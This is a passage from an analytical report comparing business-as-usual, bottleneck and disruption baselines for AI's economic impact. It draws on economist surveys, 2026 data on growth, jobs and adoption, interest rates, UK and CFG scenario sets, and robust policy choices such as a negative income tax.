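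If GDP grew at the economists' 3.3 percent, it would be about 6.5 percent higher in 2030 than with 2 percent growth. That gain is somewhat smaller than in the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues, although the rapid condition includes capable robots and even the extreme scenario does not. The economists must therefore expect slow adoption, small gains or strong bottlenecks. In their written explanations, they most often said that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips.

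The economists expect larger changes in work. The labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6 percent at the start of 2025. Their median forecast for 2050 is 58.3 percent without assuming a particular pace of AI progress, and 55 percent if progress is rapid. Ageing explains part of the decline, since they expect 59.2 percent even if AI progresses slowly. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall under rapid progress, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

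The economists expect unemployment of only 6 percent under rapid progress, in both 2030 and 2050. They apparently think many people who lose their jobs will stop looking for work, in which case the official unemployment rate would leave out much of the job loss. They put the labour share at 45 percent in 2050, about the same as in the extreme scenario in 2030.

Assumptions about robots also affect which jobs people expect to shrink. Under rapid progress, the economists expect skilled trades and industrial work to fall from 13 percent of the labour force to 8 percent by 2050, while business and analytical jobs keep a share of about 20 percent. In the extreme scenario, cognitive employment falls by 21.5 percent in less than four years and manual workers are in short supply. The two studies group occupations differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they imply opposite choices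 for a young person deciding between accounting and plumbing.

### When the public's beliefs go through the model

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would replace workers, and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs. They then put each person's answers into their model, rather than asking people about GDP.

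The median respondent expects AI to handle six of the eight tasks by 2030, and people to use it for 40 percent of what it can do. Respondents' full sets of answers imply a median GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path, close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of these estimates ranges from 3 to 19 percent, so members of the public also disagree widely. About 30 percent think AI saves no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent think it cuts the time by at least half.

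A gain of 8.6 percent by 2030 implies average growth of about 3.7 percent a year over five years. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly for a growth forecast, the median answer for those years was 2.4 percent. The surveys took place at different times with different people, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference. People may not have worked out what their beliefs about AI imply for growth, or they may expect problems that the model omits, such as a recession. Slow adoption can't explain the difference, because the model already includes the respondents' own estimates of adoption.

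The model could also be converting the survey answers inaccurately. When Korinek and colleagues asked cognitive workers about their own jobs, the median answer was that AI could do tasks that take up 27 percent of their hours by 2030. Answers about the list of eight tasks implied 71 percent. Using the lower figure would shrink the product behind the GDP estimate by more than 60 percent and put the public's beliefs between the modest and substantial scenarios. People know their own work better than they know contract law or tax returns, so the lower figure deserves at least as much weight as the higher one.

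### Disagreement about AI or about the economy?

Cunningham, who compiled the list of published estimates, concluded that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will progress. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of the economists' forecasts into three parts: disagreement about which scenario will happen, disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and each economist's own uncertainty.

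The economists' own uncertainty accounts for about 84 percent of the variance in their forecasts of growth by 2030. Disagreement about AI's economic effects accounts for 16.1 percent, and disagreement about its capabilities for 0.3 percent. For labour force participation in 2050, these two shares are 39.7 percent and 0.2 percent. By this measure, about 98 percent or more of the disagreement between economists is about what capable AI would do to the economy.

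Some of this disagreement may actually be about AI capabilities. Each scenario combines capabilities in research, software, creative work and robotics, so two economists who both assume rapid progress may be imagining different AI systems. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small, because respondents' written explanations suggest that most of them understood the scenarios in similar ways.

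The choice of baseline changes expected growth only slightly, but this result depends on the economists' view that AI capabilities have little effect on growth. Their median growth forecasts for 2030 are 2.0 percent with slow progress, 2.6 percent with moderate progress and 3.3 percent with rapid progress. A quarter of them put the chance of slow progress at 17 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 60 percent or more. Yet shifting that 43-point difference from slow to moderate progress raises expected growth by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

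The same calculation shows that the pace of AI progress matters far more to someone who starts from the disruption baseline. Suppose a forecaster expects growth of 30 percent with rapid progress and 2.5 percent otherwise. Raising the chance of rapid progress from 7 to 20 percent, roughly the range of the middle half of the economists, then adds 3.6 percentage points to expected growth. This view would barely affect the survey's results, because few respondents held it and Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10 percent when they measured the variance. Such forecasts are much more prominent in Cunningham's list, so he and Karger and colleagues could both be right about the people they studied.

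## What the evidence to the end of 2026 shows

Generative AI had been widely available for about four years by the end of 2026, long enough to start comparing the three baselines with events. No economy yet runs on human-level AI, so the comparison is indirect and relies on what each baseline implies about the transition to it. Under business as usual, the early effects should be small and slow. Under bottlenecks, prices should rise for whatever AI needs but can't supply. Disruption requires a huge stock of computing hardware and should eventually reduce demand for human cognitive work.

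### Growth, investment and productivity

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November. That is more than twice the official baseline and within the 4 to 5 percent that Moll and Imas consider reasonable for the next 10 to 15 years. But the figure covers only three months, in which GDP rose about 1.1 percent. The economy grew slightly faster in the third quarter of 2023, when few firms had gone beyond experimenting with chatbots.

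The 2026 figure also includes a boom in data centre construction, which adds to GDP even if the AI in those data centres never makes anyone more productive. Forecasters have to subtract that construction before they can use growth to judge how useful AI is.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy to estimate how much the AI boom has raised GDP. He calculates that by the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. He assumes that three quarters of this extra money went on imports, which add nothing to American output, so he estimates that the buildout raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Rising share prices, which encourage people to spend, bring the total to about 0.6 percent.

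The boom began in mid-2024, so 0.6 percent is roughly a quarter of a percentage point of growth a year. Furman warns in *What If*, a companion page of simulations, that the Fed's model tends to show small responses to any change. But even if the true effect were twice as large, AI spending would explain only a small part of recent growth.

The boom has also coincided with weaker investment elsewhere. Private investment other than data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Spending on factory construction fell 22 percent in a year. Brainard (2025), a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, argues that AI companies' demand for capital raises financing costs for everyone and crowds out other investment. AI may not be the only cause of the fall, but her account fits the bottleneck baseline. Rising memory chip prices also fit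 it. They are now making consumer electronics more expensive, according to the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics (2026). But any investment boom this fast would strain suppliers, so higher prices are only weak evidence about AI itself.

Productivity is a better test, but economists disagree about whether AI has raised it. In *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Ma (2026) reported in February Erik Brynjolfsson's view that the gains had started to arrive after productivity growth doubled in 2025. Brynjolfsson explains this with a "J-curve", in which firms first spend time and money reorganising around a new technology, which adds little to measured output, and benefit only later. Four economists at the Federal Reserve Board are more sceptical. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that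 AI's effect on national productivity looks small so far and that the recent pickup probably has causes older than generative AI. Furman thinks he can see early signs of a gain, but calls them "debatable and not large".

Later figures favour the sceptics. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour was 2.1 percent higher than a year before, at the low end of its range over the past two years. Growth should have held up better if a liftoff had begun in 2025. But the J-curve makes the liftoff claim hard to refute, because its supporters can attribute weak productivity to reorganisation and strong productivity to the gains that follow. The figures suggest that large gains have not yet arrived, but they are little evidence about whether such gains will arrive by 2035.

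The buildout may matter more for the computing capacity it creates. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that American investment will average about 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, more than during the canal, railway, electrification or telecommunications booms. That investment would complete 183 gigawatts of capacity by 2032. At 75 watts per worker, the figure implied by Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI, this could run the equivalent of about 2.4 billion workers. The true number could be far smaller, because Epoch's estimate is very uncertain and companies will use much of the capacity to train new models. Still, if the plans go ahead, a shortage of hardware will be a weaker argument against disruption in the 2030s than it is now.

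The plans may not go ahead. The combined capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will probably exceed their operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time, so they increasingly rely on borrowing and leases. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026) warns that productivity may have to nearly triple for the investment to pay off. The spending shows how much these companies are willing to bet on AI, but companies have overbuilt before.

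### Jobs

Evidence that AI has changed who gets hired is stronger than evidence that it has reduced employment overall. The best-known American study, Stanford's *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP. The records cover 3.5 to 5 million employees at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. The study sorts occupations into fifths by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

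Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed jobs is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent in the whole sample.

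*Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (Banque de France, October 2026), measures both hiring and employment in France by combining administrative records of people starting and leaving jobs with a survey of how firms use AI. From November 2022 to March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. The gap shrinks with age, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Yet total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

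These results are compatible because young people also left exposed jobs less often. Departures fell by 23 percent in the most exposed occupations and by 6 percent in the least exposed. Suppose an employer has 100 young workers and normally hires 20 and loses 20 each year. If hiring falls by 28 percent and departures by 23 percent, it hires 14.4 and loses 15.4, so its young workforce shrinks by only one person a year. A 28 percent fall in hiring can therefore be very bad for someone looking for a first job while barely changing national employment.

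| Study | Main measure | Result for young people | Result for all workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, US | Number employed | 19% gap between exposed and other jobs | No widespread displacement |
| Bergeaud and colleagues, France | Permanent hires and departures | Hires down 28% in exposed jobs, 7.5% in others | No significant difference at intensive users of AI |
| Fairlie and Wu, US | Unemployment | No significant rise among recent graduates | Not studied |

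*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), the last study in the table, is a useful check because it uses a national household survey instead of one company's clients. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who had stopped looking but still wanted a job raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change that result. The survey is too small to rule out a modest effect in particular occupations, but it is evidence against a general collapse in graduate employment.

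It is still unclear whether AI caused the gap in the payroll data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive. The gap shrinks when they control for each occupation's education requirements, some of the difference in trends predates ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. Rising interest rates, which hit technology firms hard in 2022, are an obvious alternative explanation, but the gap kept widening long after rates peaked and remains when the researchers exclude technology firms. It is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI more to automate tasks than to assist with them, which higher interest rates would not explain.

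Statistics Canada, by contrast, found no broad sign in 2026 that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so a weak market for all young workers could explain some of what other studies attribute to AI. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (June 2026) that researchers could not yet determine the total effect, because too little time had passed and firms' use of AI was still modest.

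Changes in employment by age and occupation are more useful for choosing a baseline than the totals. Employment fell among young people in occupations that depend on written, standardised knowledge, and rose among experienced people in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that tacit knowledge slows AI down, but it also fits the start of a disruption in which AI takes over the easily learned work first. The same gap among experienced workers would be hard to reconcile with business as usual, but it hasn't appeared yet.

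### How much work firms do with AI

Surveys of AI adoption produce very different numbers because they ask different questions. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. While the question covered only use in producing goods and services, the share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent in autumn 2023 to 9.7 percent in August 2025. In France, Genre and Parpais (2026) found that 67 percent of firms were using generative AI at the start of 2026. Their survey counted experimental use and left out firms with fewer than 20 employees, which are common in the American data. In surveys of American workers, close to half say they use AI.

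None of these figures measures the share of work done with AI. A firm with 500 employees, three of whom draft letters with a chatbot, counts as a user just as much as a firm that has reorganised its whole customer service around AI. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI was involved in only 1.4 percent of the economy's work in mid-2026.

In the French survey, only 31 percent of the firms that used generative AI had already seen productivity gains, or about 21 percent of all firms surveyed. Thirty-eight percent of firms said a lack of uses for AI was the main thing stopping them from using it more. Carollo and colleagues likewise found that adoption in the United States was growing rapidly but that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all.

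Firm surveys can also miss some use, because employees may use AI without telling their managers. But unreported use is more likely to save a worker an hour than to change how a firm operates. The adoption figures therefore support the business-as-usual account of the present. AI has reached firms far faster than electric motors did, but most firms have yet to reorganise around it.

Firms are reorganising slowly around AI, but adoption could speed up abruptly if better systems required less reorganisation. A firm that can't find a use for a chatbot might easily find one for a system that does a whole job. Low adoption of today's AI is therefore much better evidence about the next two years than about the use of human-level AI.

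### What interest rates imply about investors' expectations

*AGI and the EMH*, a 2023 essay by Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish, argues that long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if investors expect AI to bring either explosive growth or a high risk of human extinction. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die soon, so in either case they would lend only at high rates. Rates were low at the time, and the essay concluded that investors expected neither outcome within 30 years.

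The standard formula is:

real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth in consumption per person

Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to them as they get richer. If impatience is 1 percent a year and θ is 1, growth of 2 percent implies an interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent implies 31 percent.

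Investors who are unsure would demand much less than 31 percent. Suppose they expect growth of 2 percent for ten years and think it might then jump to 30 percent for the next twenty. The table shows the interest rate they would require on a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end.

| Chance of the jump | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
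| 50% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 21.7% |

The first few rows are close together because the bond pays a fixed amount. If growth is explosive, people become so rich that the payment is worth almost nothing to them. A 10 percent chance of explosive growth therefore makes the bond worth about 10 percent less today, which is only a third of a percentage point a year spread over 30 years. We can infer from interest rates that investors aren't confident of explosive growth, but not whether they give it a 10 percent chance or none.

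Inflation-protected 30-year US government bonds paid about 1.5 percent at the start of 2023 and about 2.5 percent in mid-2025. In this example, a rise of one percentage point matches a change in the chance of explosive growth from zero to 25 percent. But government borrowing and the Federal Reserve's decisions also raise rates. AI can raise them even if nobody expects explosive growth, because building data centres takes a lot of capital, as Brainard points out.

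*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, avoids some of these problems by looking only at the days around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term interest rates typically fell after the releases and stayed lower for weeks. In the economists' model, this means that investors lowered their growth forecasts or came to think extreme outcomes (extinction or extraordinary abundance) were less likely. The result makes it less plausible that expectations of AI caused the rise in rates since 2023.

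Both tests assume that bond buyers expect to share in the gains. People who expect AI to take their jobs have a reason to save more, which would push rates down even if explosive growth were coming. Share prices are also ambiguous. By Furman's figures, seven companies involved in the buildout account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's release, but their shareholders could do very well under the bottleneck baseline too. Market prices are fairly strong evidence that few investors are sure of disruption, but they are weak evidence against giving it a one in ten chance, and investors can be wrong.

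### A forecast of 2026 written in 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, published the scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. It described each year up to 2026. He anticipated that ordinary people would talk to chatbots, that models would do better by reasoning through intermediate steps, that companies would spend $100 million on a single training run, and that governments would restrict exports of AI chips. Some progress was faster than he expected. He expected AI to match expert players of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but a system from Meta reached about that level in 2022.

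His predictions about society were much less accurate. He expected AI-powered propaganda and censorship to become so effective that the internet would split into separate ideological territories. AI-generated propaganda is now common, and some governments censor the internet heavily, but nothing like that split has happened in the West.

This record gives some support to people who forecast disruption, but mainly to their forecasts of when AI will gain new capabilities. It also comes from only one scenario, which became famous partly because it proved accurate. Its successes are of little help in predicting economic growth. A forecaster who trusted Kokotajlo completely about the technology of 2026 would still have had to work out separately that productivity would grow by about 2 percent.

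### Why small effects fit opposite futures

Korinek and colleagues' scenarios hardly diverge until after 2027. The researchers think the small effects on jobs so far could mean either that AI's impact will stay small or that the economy is at the very beginning of a much larger change. The available data fit both explanations, a situation economists call an identification problem.

AI does too little of the economy's work for productivity growth to show whether the modest or the extreme scenario is closer to the truth. If AI assists with 1.4 percent of that work and each use brings the gain assumed in the modest scenario, it has raised total factor productivity by about 0.25 percent. With the much larger gain per use assumed in the extreme scenario, the increase is about 0.7 percent. Spread over the years since ChatGPT's release, the difference is little more than 0.1 percentage points a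 year, and productivity growth normally varies by far more.

By Bayes' rule, the national statistics of 2026 should barely change the odds anyone gives one baseline over another, though they do count against forecasts that large effects would have arrived by now. Other observations could be much more informative, some within a few years.

| What to watch for | What it would support | When |
|---|---|---|
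| The employment gap spreads to experienced workers, and their pay falls | Disruption or bottlenecks, over business as usual | Monthly data |
| Output per hour grows well above 3% a year without faster data-centre spending | Disruption or bottlenecks, over business as usual | From 2028 |
| Most firms use AI intensively and report productivity gains | Fast diffusion | By early 2029 |
| Pay for physical work rises sharply while pay for cognitive work falls | Bottlenecks | By 2030 |
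| Robots match people at varied physical jobs at similar cost | Disruption, over bottlenecks | Around 2030, on an optimistic forecast |
| GDP per person grows 15% in a year | Disruption | By 2033, under Moll's bet |

The first sign should be the easiest to follow, because the Stanford team announced in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that it would update its main results every month. For firms, Genre and Parpais report from the Banque de France survey that firms expect larger productivity gains and a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. If those gains have not appeared by 2029, the case for slow diffusion will be stronger.

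Bottlenecks and disruption are harder to tell from each other than from business as usual, because wages can rise for years before they collapse, as in Korinek and Suh's model. Rising pay for electricians in 2029 would be good evidence that AI was having large effects, but it would not show whether people will remain necessary. Progress in robotics would be better evidence on that question, as would evidence from inside AI companies that their research kept getting faster without more chips or staff.

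A crash in AI investment would not prove that AI was just another technology, though many people would read it that way. Investors in railways and fibre-optic cables also lost fortunes, and the networks they had paid for went on to change the economy. Furman estimates that if the data-centre boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, American growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. A crash would also delay disruption by making chips and power plants harder to finance, but it would not show what human-level AI could do once somebody built it.

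## Forecasting social change and planning with more than one baseline

Statistics from 2026 can't show which baseline is right, but governments still have to decide on taxes, benefits and security rules. Those decisions depend on outcomes that growth models mostly leave out, such as who controls the leading AI systems, whether criminals can exploit them and whether voters accept them. A forecaster can reason from one technical assumption to a whole society, as Hanson did with brain emulations. Public bodies more often write several scenarios and test their plans against each.

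### The UK government's five scenarios

Britain's Government Office for Science published such a set, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026. In the foreword, the chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, hopes that departments will use it as a "shared baseline". She uses the word in yet another sense, to mean a set of futures with no probabilities attached. Like CBO's projection, the scenarios leave out new government policy, so that officials can see what their own plans would change.

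The Office built the scenarios from six "critical uncertainties", which it considers very important to the future of AI and very hard to predict. They are AI's capability, its distribution among companies and countries, its security, its adoption, its effect on jobs and the degree of global cooperation. Each has a scale from 1 to 5 between plausible extremes for 2030. The original 2023 exercise had five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. The Office discarded the incoherent ones, and experts chose the five most diverse and informative from the remaining 13. For 2026 it rewrote the scenarios and separated job displacement from adoption, because wide use of AI doesn't necessarily mean it replaces workers.

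The five scenarios follow three trajectories. If progress slows, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. If progress continues, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. If progress takes off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all of them, and only this trajectory fully meets the definition of human-level AI.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
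|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than that of 2026, because progress in the slow scenarios doesn't slow until after 2028.

### Similar AI, different societies

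The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios have the same AI, which can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Most firms use AI to produce more instead of cutting staff, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, an AI replacement costs much less than a person. Most firms automate many of their remote jobs, and only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones.

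Ownership widens the gap in Transformation Economy because two American companies hold nearly the whole market, so much of the profit leaves Britain. Income tax receipts fall while welfare spending rises. Consumers also spend less, which cancels almost all the growth expected from AI, much as in Imas's example of an island with fish and coconuts.

The two slow scenarios differ most in security and in who controls AI. In Open Frontier, open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, nearly match closed ones. Businesses can adapt them cheaply, and countries depend less on the United States. But users can remove safeguards, and attackers generally outpace defenders, whereas defenders generally keep up in Slow Burn, where AI is equally capable.

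In this exercise, scenarios with the same capability score differ about as much on the other five scales as scenarios with different capability scores. The differences on those five scales add up to 10 points between Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and to 9 between the two slow scenarios. Pairs with different capability scores average 9.6. Transformation Economy is closer to Take-Off, at 6 points, than to Augmented Growth. The experts chose the scenarios for their diversity, so these sums don't prove that capability matters little in the real world. But a department that tested its plans against only one scenario per trajectory would miss much of what the experts thought plausible.

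Public anger is also a poor guide to which scenario is under way. Populist parties campaign against AI both in Transformation Economy, where many people have lost their jobs to it, and in Slow Burn, where few have.

None of the scenarios pairs very capable AI with slow adoption, the combination Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The Office acknowledges that it generally assumed better AI would spread faster, and that legal, organisational and cultural barriers could prevent this.

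The scenarios also leave out explosive growth before 2030. In Take-Off, growth only matches the post-war boom, about 4 percent a year in the United States, and the Office expects "unprecedented levels" to be possible only in the following decade. In Augmented Growth, the economy could expand by as much as a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9 percent a year. Even the most extreme British scenario is therefore close to Moll and Imas's baseline for growth to 2030, although its effects on jobs and security belong to the disruption baseline.

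### Does a business-as-usual scenario exist?

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, rejects the business-as-usual baseline. According to CFG's *The future of AI*, "there is no business-as-usual scenario", because widespread use of existing AI would be enough to change work and culture. CFG sorts futures by whether automated research makes AI advance rapidly and by whether one actor or many control the most advanced systems. It describes five scenarios with two endings each.

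Yet one of the ten endings looks a lot like normal technology. In "A bright winter", an enormous training run in 2027 brings only modest gains, and AI shares crash. Firms take years to build AI into complex work, and by 2029 people increasingly see it as "just another tool in society's toolkit".

Much of the disagreement is over what counts as usual. Even a normal technology in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, such as electricity, can change how factories, homes and cities work. CFG's argument is therefore a good objection to planning for no change, but it doesn't refute the view that AI will diffuse slowly. Climate researchers have had a similar dispute over calling RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions, "business as usual". Critics objected that the label made an unlikely worst case look like the expected outcome.

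Some of the events that lead to the bright winter have not happened on schedule. In that scenario, a lack of data and investment has stopped companies from training ever-larger models by late 2026. In reality, spending on data centres was booming, and METR had found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. This is evidence against an early stall in AI progress, but AI could still spread slowly without one.

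Narayanan and Kapoor also think that detailed scenarios suit only the rival worldview. *AI 2027* can follow a single company because a breakthrough there determines what happens everywhere else. If AI's effects depend instead on how thousands of firms, courts and ministries adapt, a scenario can't explain them by following just one organization. Detail also makes a scenario less likely to come true. If it includes ten independent events, each with an 80 percent chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 percent.

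CFG presents its scenarios as starting points for testing policies, so they can be useful even if they are unlikely. Vivid stories can still mislead readers about what is likely, as the title of *AI 2027* did. The British scenarios are less likely to mislead in this way because they mostly describe conditions in 2030 and treat adoption and jobs as separate uncertainties rather than as consequences of one breakthrough.

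### The cost of being wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor's most serious objection is to the policies that such scenarios inspire, because they argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology. A government might, for instance, let only a few licensed companies build powerful models. This might allow time to make superintelligence safe if it is close, but if AI is a normal technology, it would give those companies control of the market and leave everyone dependent on a few systems with the same flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to make society more resilient, for example by improving its defences against AI-assisted attacks.

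CFG is more worried about the opposite mistake. If AI speeds up its own development, governments could have no time to create the safeguards they had postponed. Some mistakes also can't be undone. In "Decentralised mayhem", a company releases a capable model with protections against misuse. Outsiders break the protections within months, and hackers use the altered versions, which nobody can recall, to attack retailers and local governments.

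But CFG also describes the harm Narayanan and Kapoor fear. In its "Big AI" scenario, crises over deepfakes push the United States towards restricting open models, and a few companies consolidate control. In one ending, even governments can't challenge them. So CFG values open models as a protection against concentrated power, while calling for strong defences against their misuse.

A general appeal to caution therefore supports neither side, since a released model and an entrenched monopoly are both hard to reverse. It is more useful to ask how much harm each measure would do if the baseline behind it were wrong. Requiring companies to report serious incidents would do little harm if AI is a normal technology, while banning open models could do a great deal. Better cyber defences would be useful under all three baselines.

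### The likeliest scenario and the one most worth preparing for

Someone who has to name a single future will usually name the likeliest. A planner needs to know where preparation would make the most difference:

value of preparing = probability of the scenario × harm that preparation prevents − cost of preparing

Suppose gradual change has an 80 percent chance, and preparing for it would prevent $1 billion of harm. Mass displacement has a 10 percent chance, but preparing for it would prevent $30 billion. If preparation costs $0.5 billion in each case, its expected net benefit is $0.3 billion for gradual change and $2.5 billion for mass displacement. Preparing for mass displacement should therefore come first, even though it is an eighth as likely.

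The formula depends on how much harm preparation prevents, which can be very different from the size of the disaster. Even a catastrophe doesn't justify spending money on a policy that wouldn't help. Urgency also depends on how long preparation takes. A legislature can raise benefits within weeks of a warning, but a new system for paying them may take years to build, so building the system is more urgent.

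*Infinite Potential* (Sytsma et al., 2026) reports on 26 games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026 with players from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than safety nets could cope. These warnings suggest that the people who would have to respond to an AI-driven crisis don't feel prepared. They aren't evidence that such a crisis is likely, because the games assumed one.

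Uncertainty about the pace of job losses is also a weak reason to delay measures that would help at any pace. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation caused by artificial intelligence* calls it "no excuse" for failing to help workers today. The argument is strongest for help that doesn't depend on the cause of a layoff, because someone who loses a job needs an income whether the cause was AI or a recession.

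### When a second-best policy wins

Suppose a government can afford only one large programme for displaced workers. The scores below are invented, and the best programme under each baseline scores 10. The last column shows each programme's largest shortfall from the best score across the baselines, which decision theorists call maximum regret.

| Programme | Business as usual | Bottlenecks | Disruption | Average | Maximum regret |
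|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining grants | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4.7 | 10 |
| Subsidies for moving into physical and care work | 4 | 10 | 3 | 5.7 | 7 |
| Equal payments to every adult | 0 | 4 | 10 | 4.7 | 10 |
| Income support that rises as earnings fall | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7.7 | 3 |

Income support is not the best choice under any of the three baselines, but it has the highest average score and the lowest maximum regret. It also beats dividing the money equally among the other three programmes, which would score only 4.7, 6 and 4.3 under the three baselines if benefits are proportional to spending. A policy that works in several futures can therefore be much better than a mix of policies that each work in one.

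Enough confidence in one baseline can reverse the result. Retraining grants do better on average if the government is more than 73 percent sure of business as usual and splits the remaining probability equally between the other two baselines. For each of the other two specialised programmes, the threshold is 67 percent.

Ranking second under every baseline isn't enough by itself, either. If income support scored 4.5, 4.5 and 3.5, it would still rank second under each one, but its average of 4.2 would be the lowest of the four. It wins in the table because its scores are close to the highest score under each baseline.

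### A test of durability across scenarios

The DeepMind Institute has applied a similar test to real policies. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind launched the institute in September 2026 as a forum for their own and outside researchers (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, Axios). *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), an essay dated July, evaluates eleven policies for managing economic disruption from AI. It considers each policy's feasibility and its effects on welfare and on people's agency and democratic power. It also assesses each policy's durability across scenarios, meaning how well it would hold up if AI's effects differed from what the policy's designers expected.

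A planner's baseline can differ from a forecaster's, because someone can think an extreme outcome unlikely and still want a policy that would work if it happened. Imas and Moll, for example, consider growth of 4 to 5 percent far more reasonable than double-digit growth, but Imas also evaluates policies for AGI.

A Google DeepMind research paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, comes closer to the worked example. It assesses 24 policies on labour, welfare and taxation under conditions ranging from mild disruption to an economy that no longer needs human labour. It recommends a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy.

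Under a negative income tax, the government pays people whose earnings are low and reduces the payment as they earn more:

payment = guaranteed income − withdrawal rate × earnings

With a guarantee of $15,000 and a withdrawal rate of 50 percent, someone with no earnings receives $15,000, someone who earns $20,000 receives $5,000, and payments stop at earnings of $30,000. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, unemployment in 2030 is about three times as high under extreme change as under modest change. If unemployed people earned nothing all year, total payments to them would also be about three times as high, without a new law. If nobody earned anything, everyone would receive the full $15,000, and the policy would have become a basic income.

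The payments adjust automatically, but the revenue to fund them may not. In the extreme scenario, almost all the extra income goes to capital owners, so a government that relied on taxing wages would have little extra revenue to meet the higher cost. If no one had any earnings, payments to about 270 million American adults would cost roughly $4 trillion a year, about an eighth of today's GDP. A fully automated economy could probably afford that, but only if the government could tax capital owners.

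The DeepMind paper also provides less independent support for this policy than a field trial would. An automated system of several agents did the evaluation, so the ratings are closer to structured opinion than to evidence of how people would respond. The paper comes from a company that sells the technology in question.

Governments could also change policy as events unfold. *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* argues that the forecasts of normal technology and mass displacement could describe successive stages of one transition. Governments might then begin with retraining and move on to redistribution. But the early stage may give little warning of the later one, since wages in Korinek and Suh's model can double before they collapse. Governments would therefore have to prepare for redistribution while retraining still seemed to be working.

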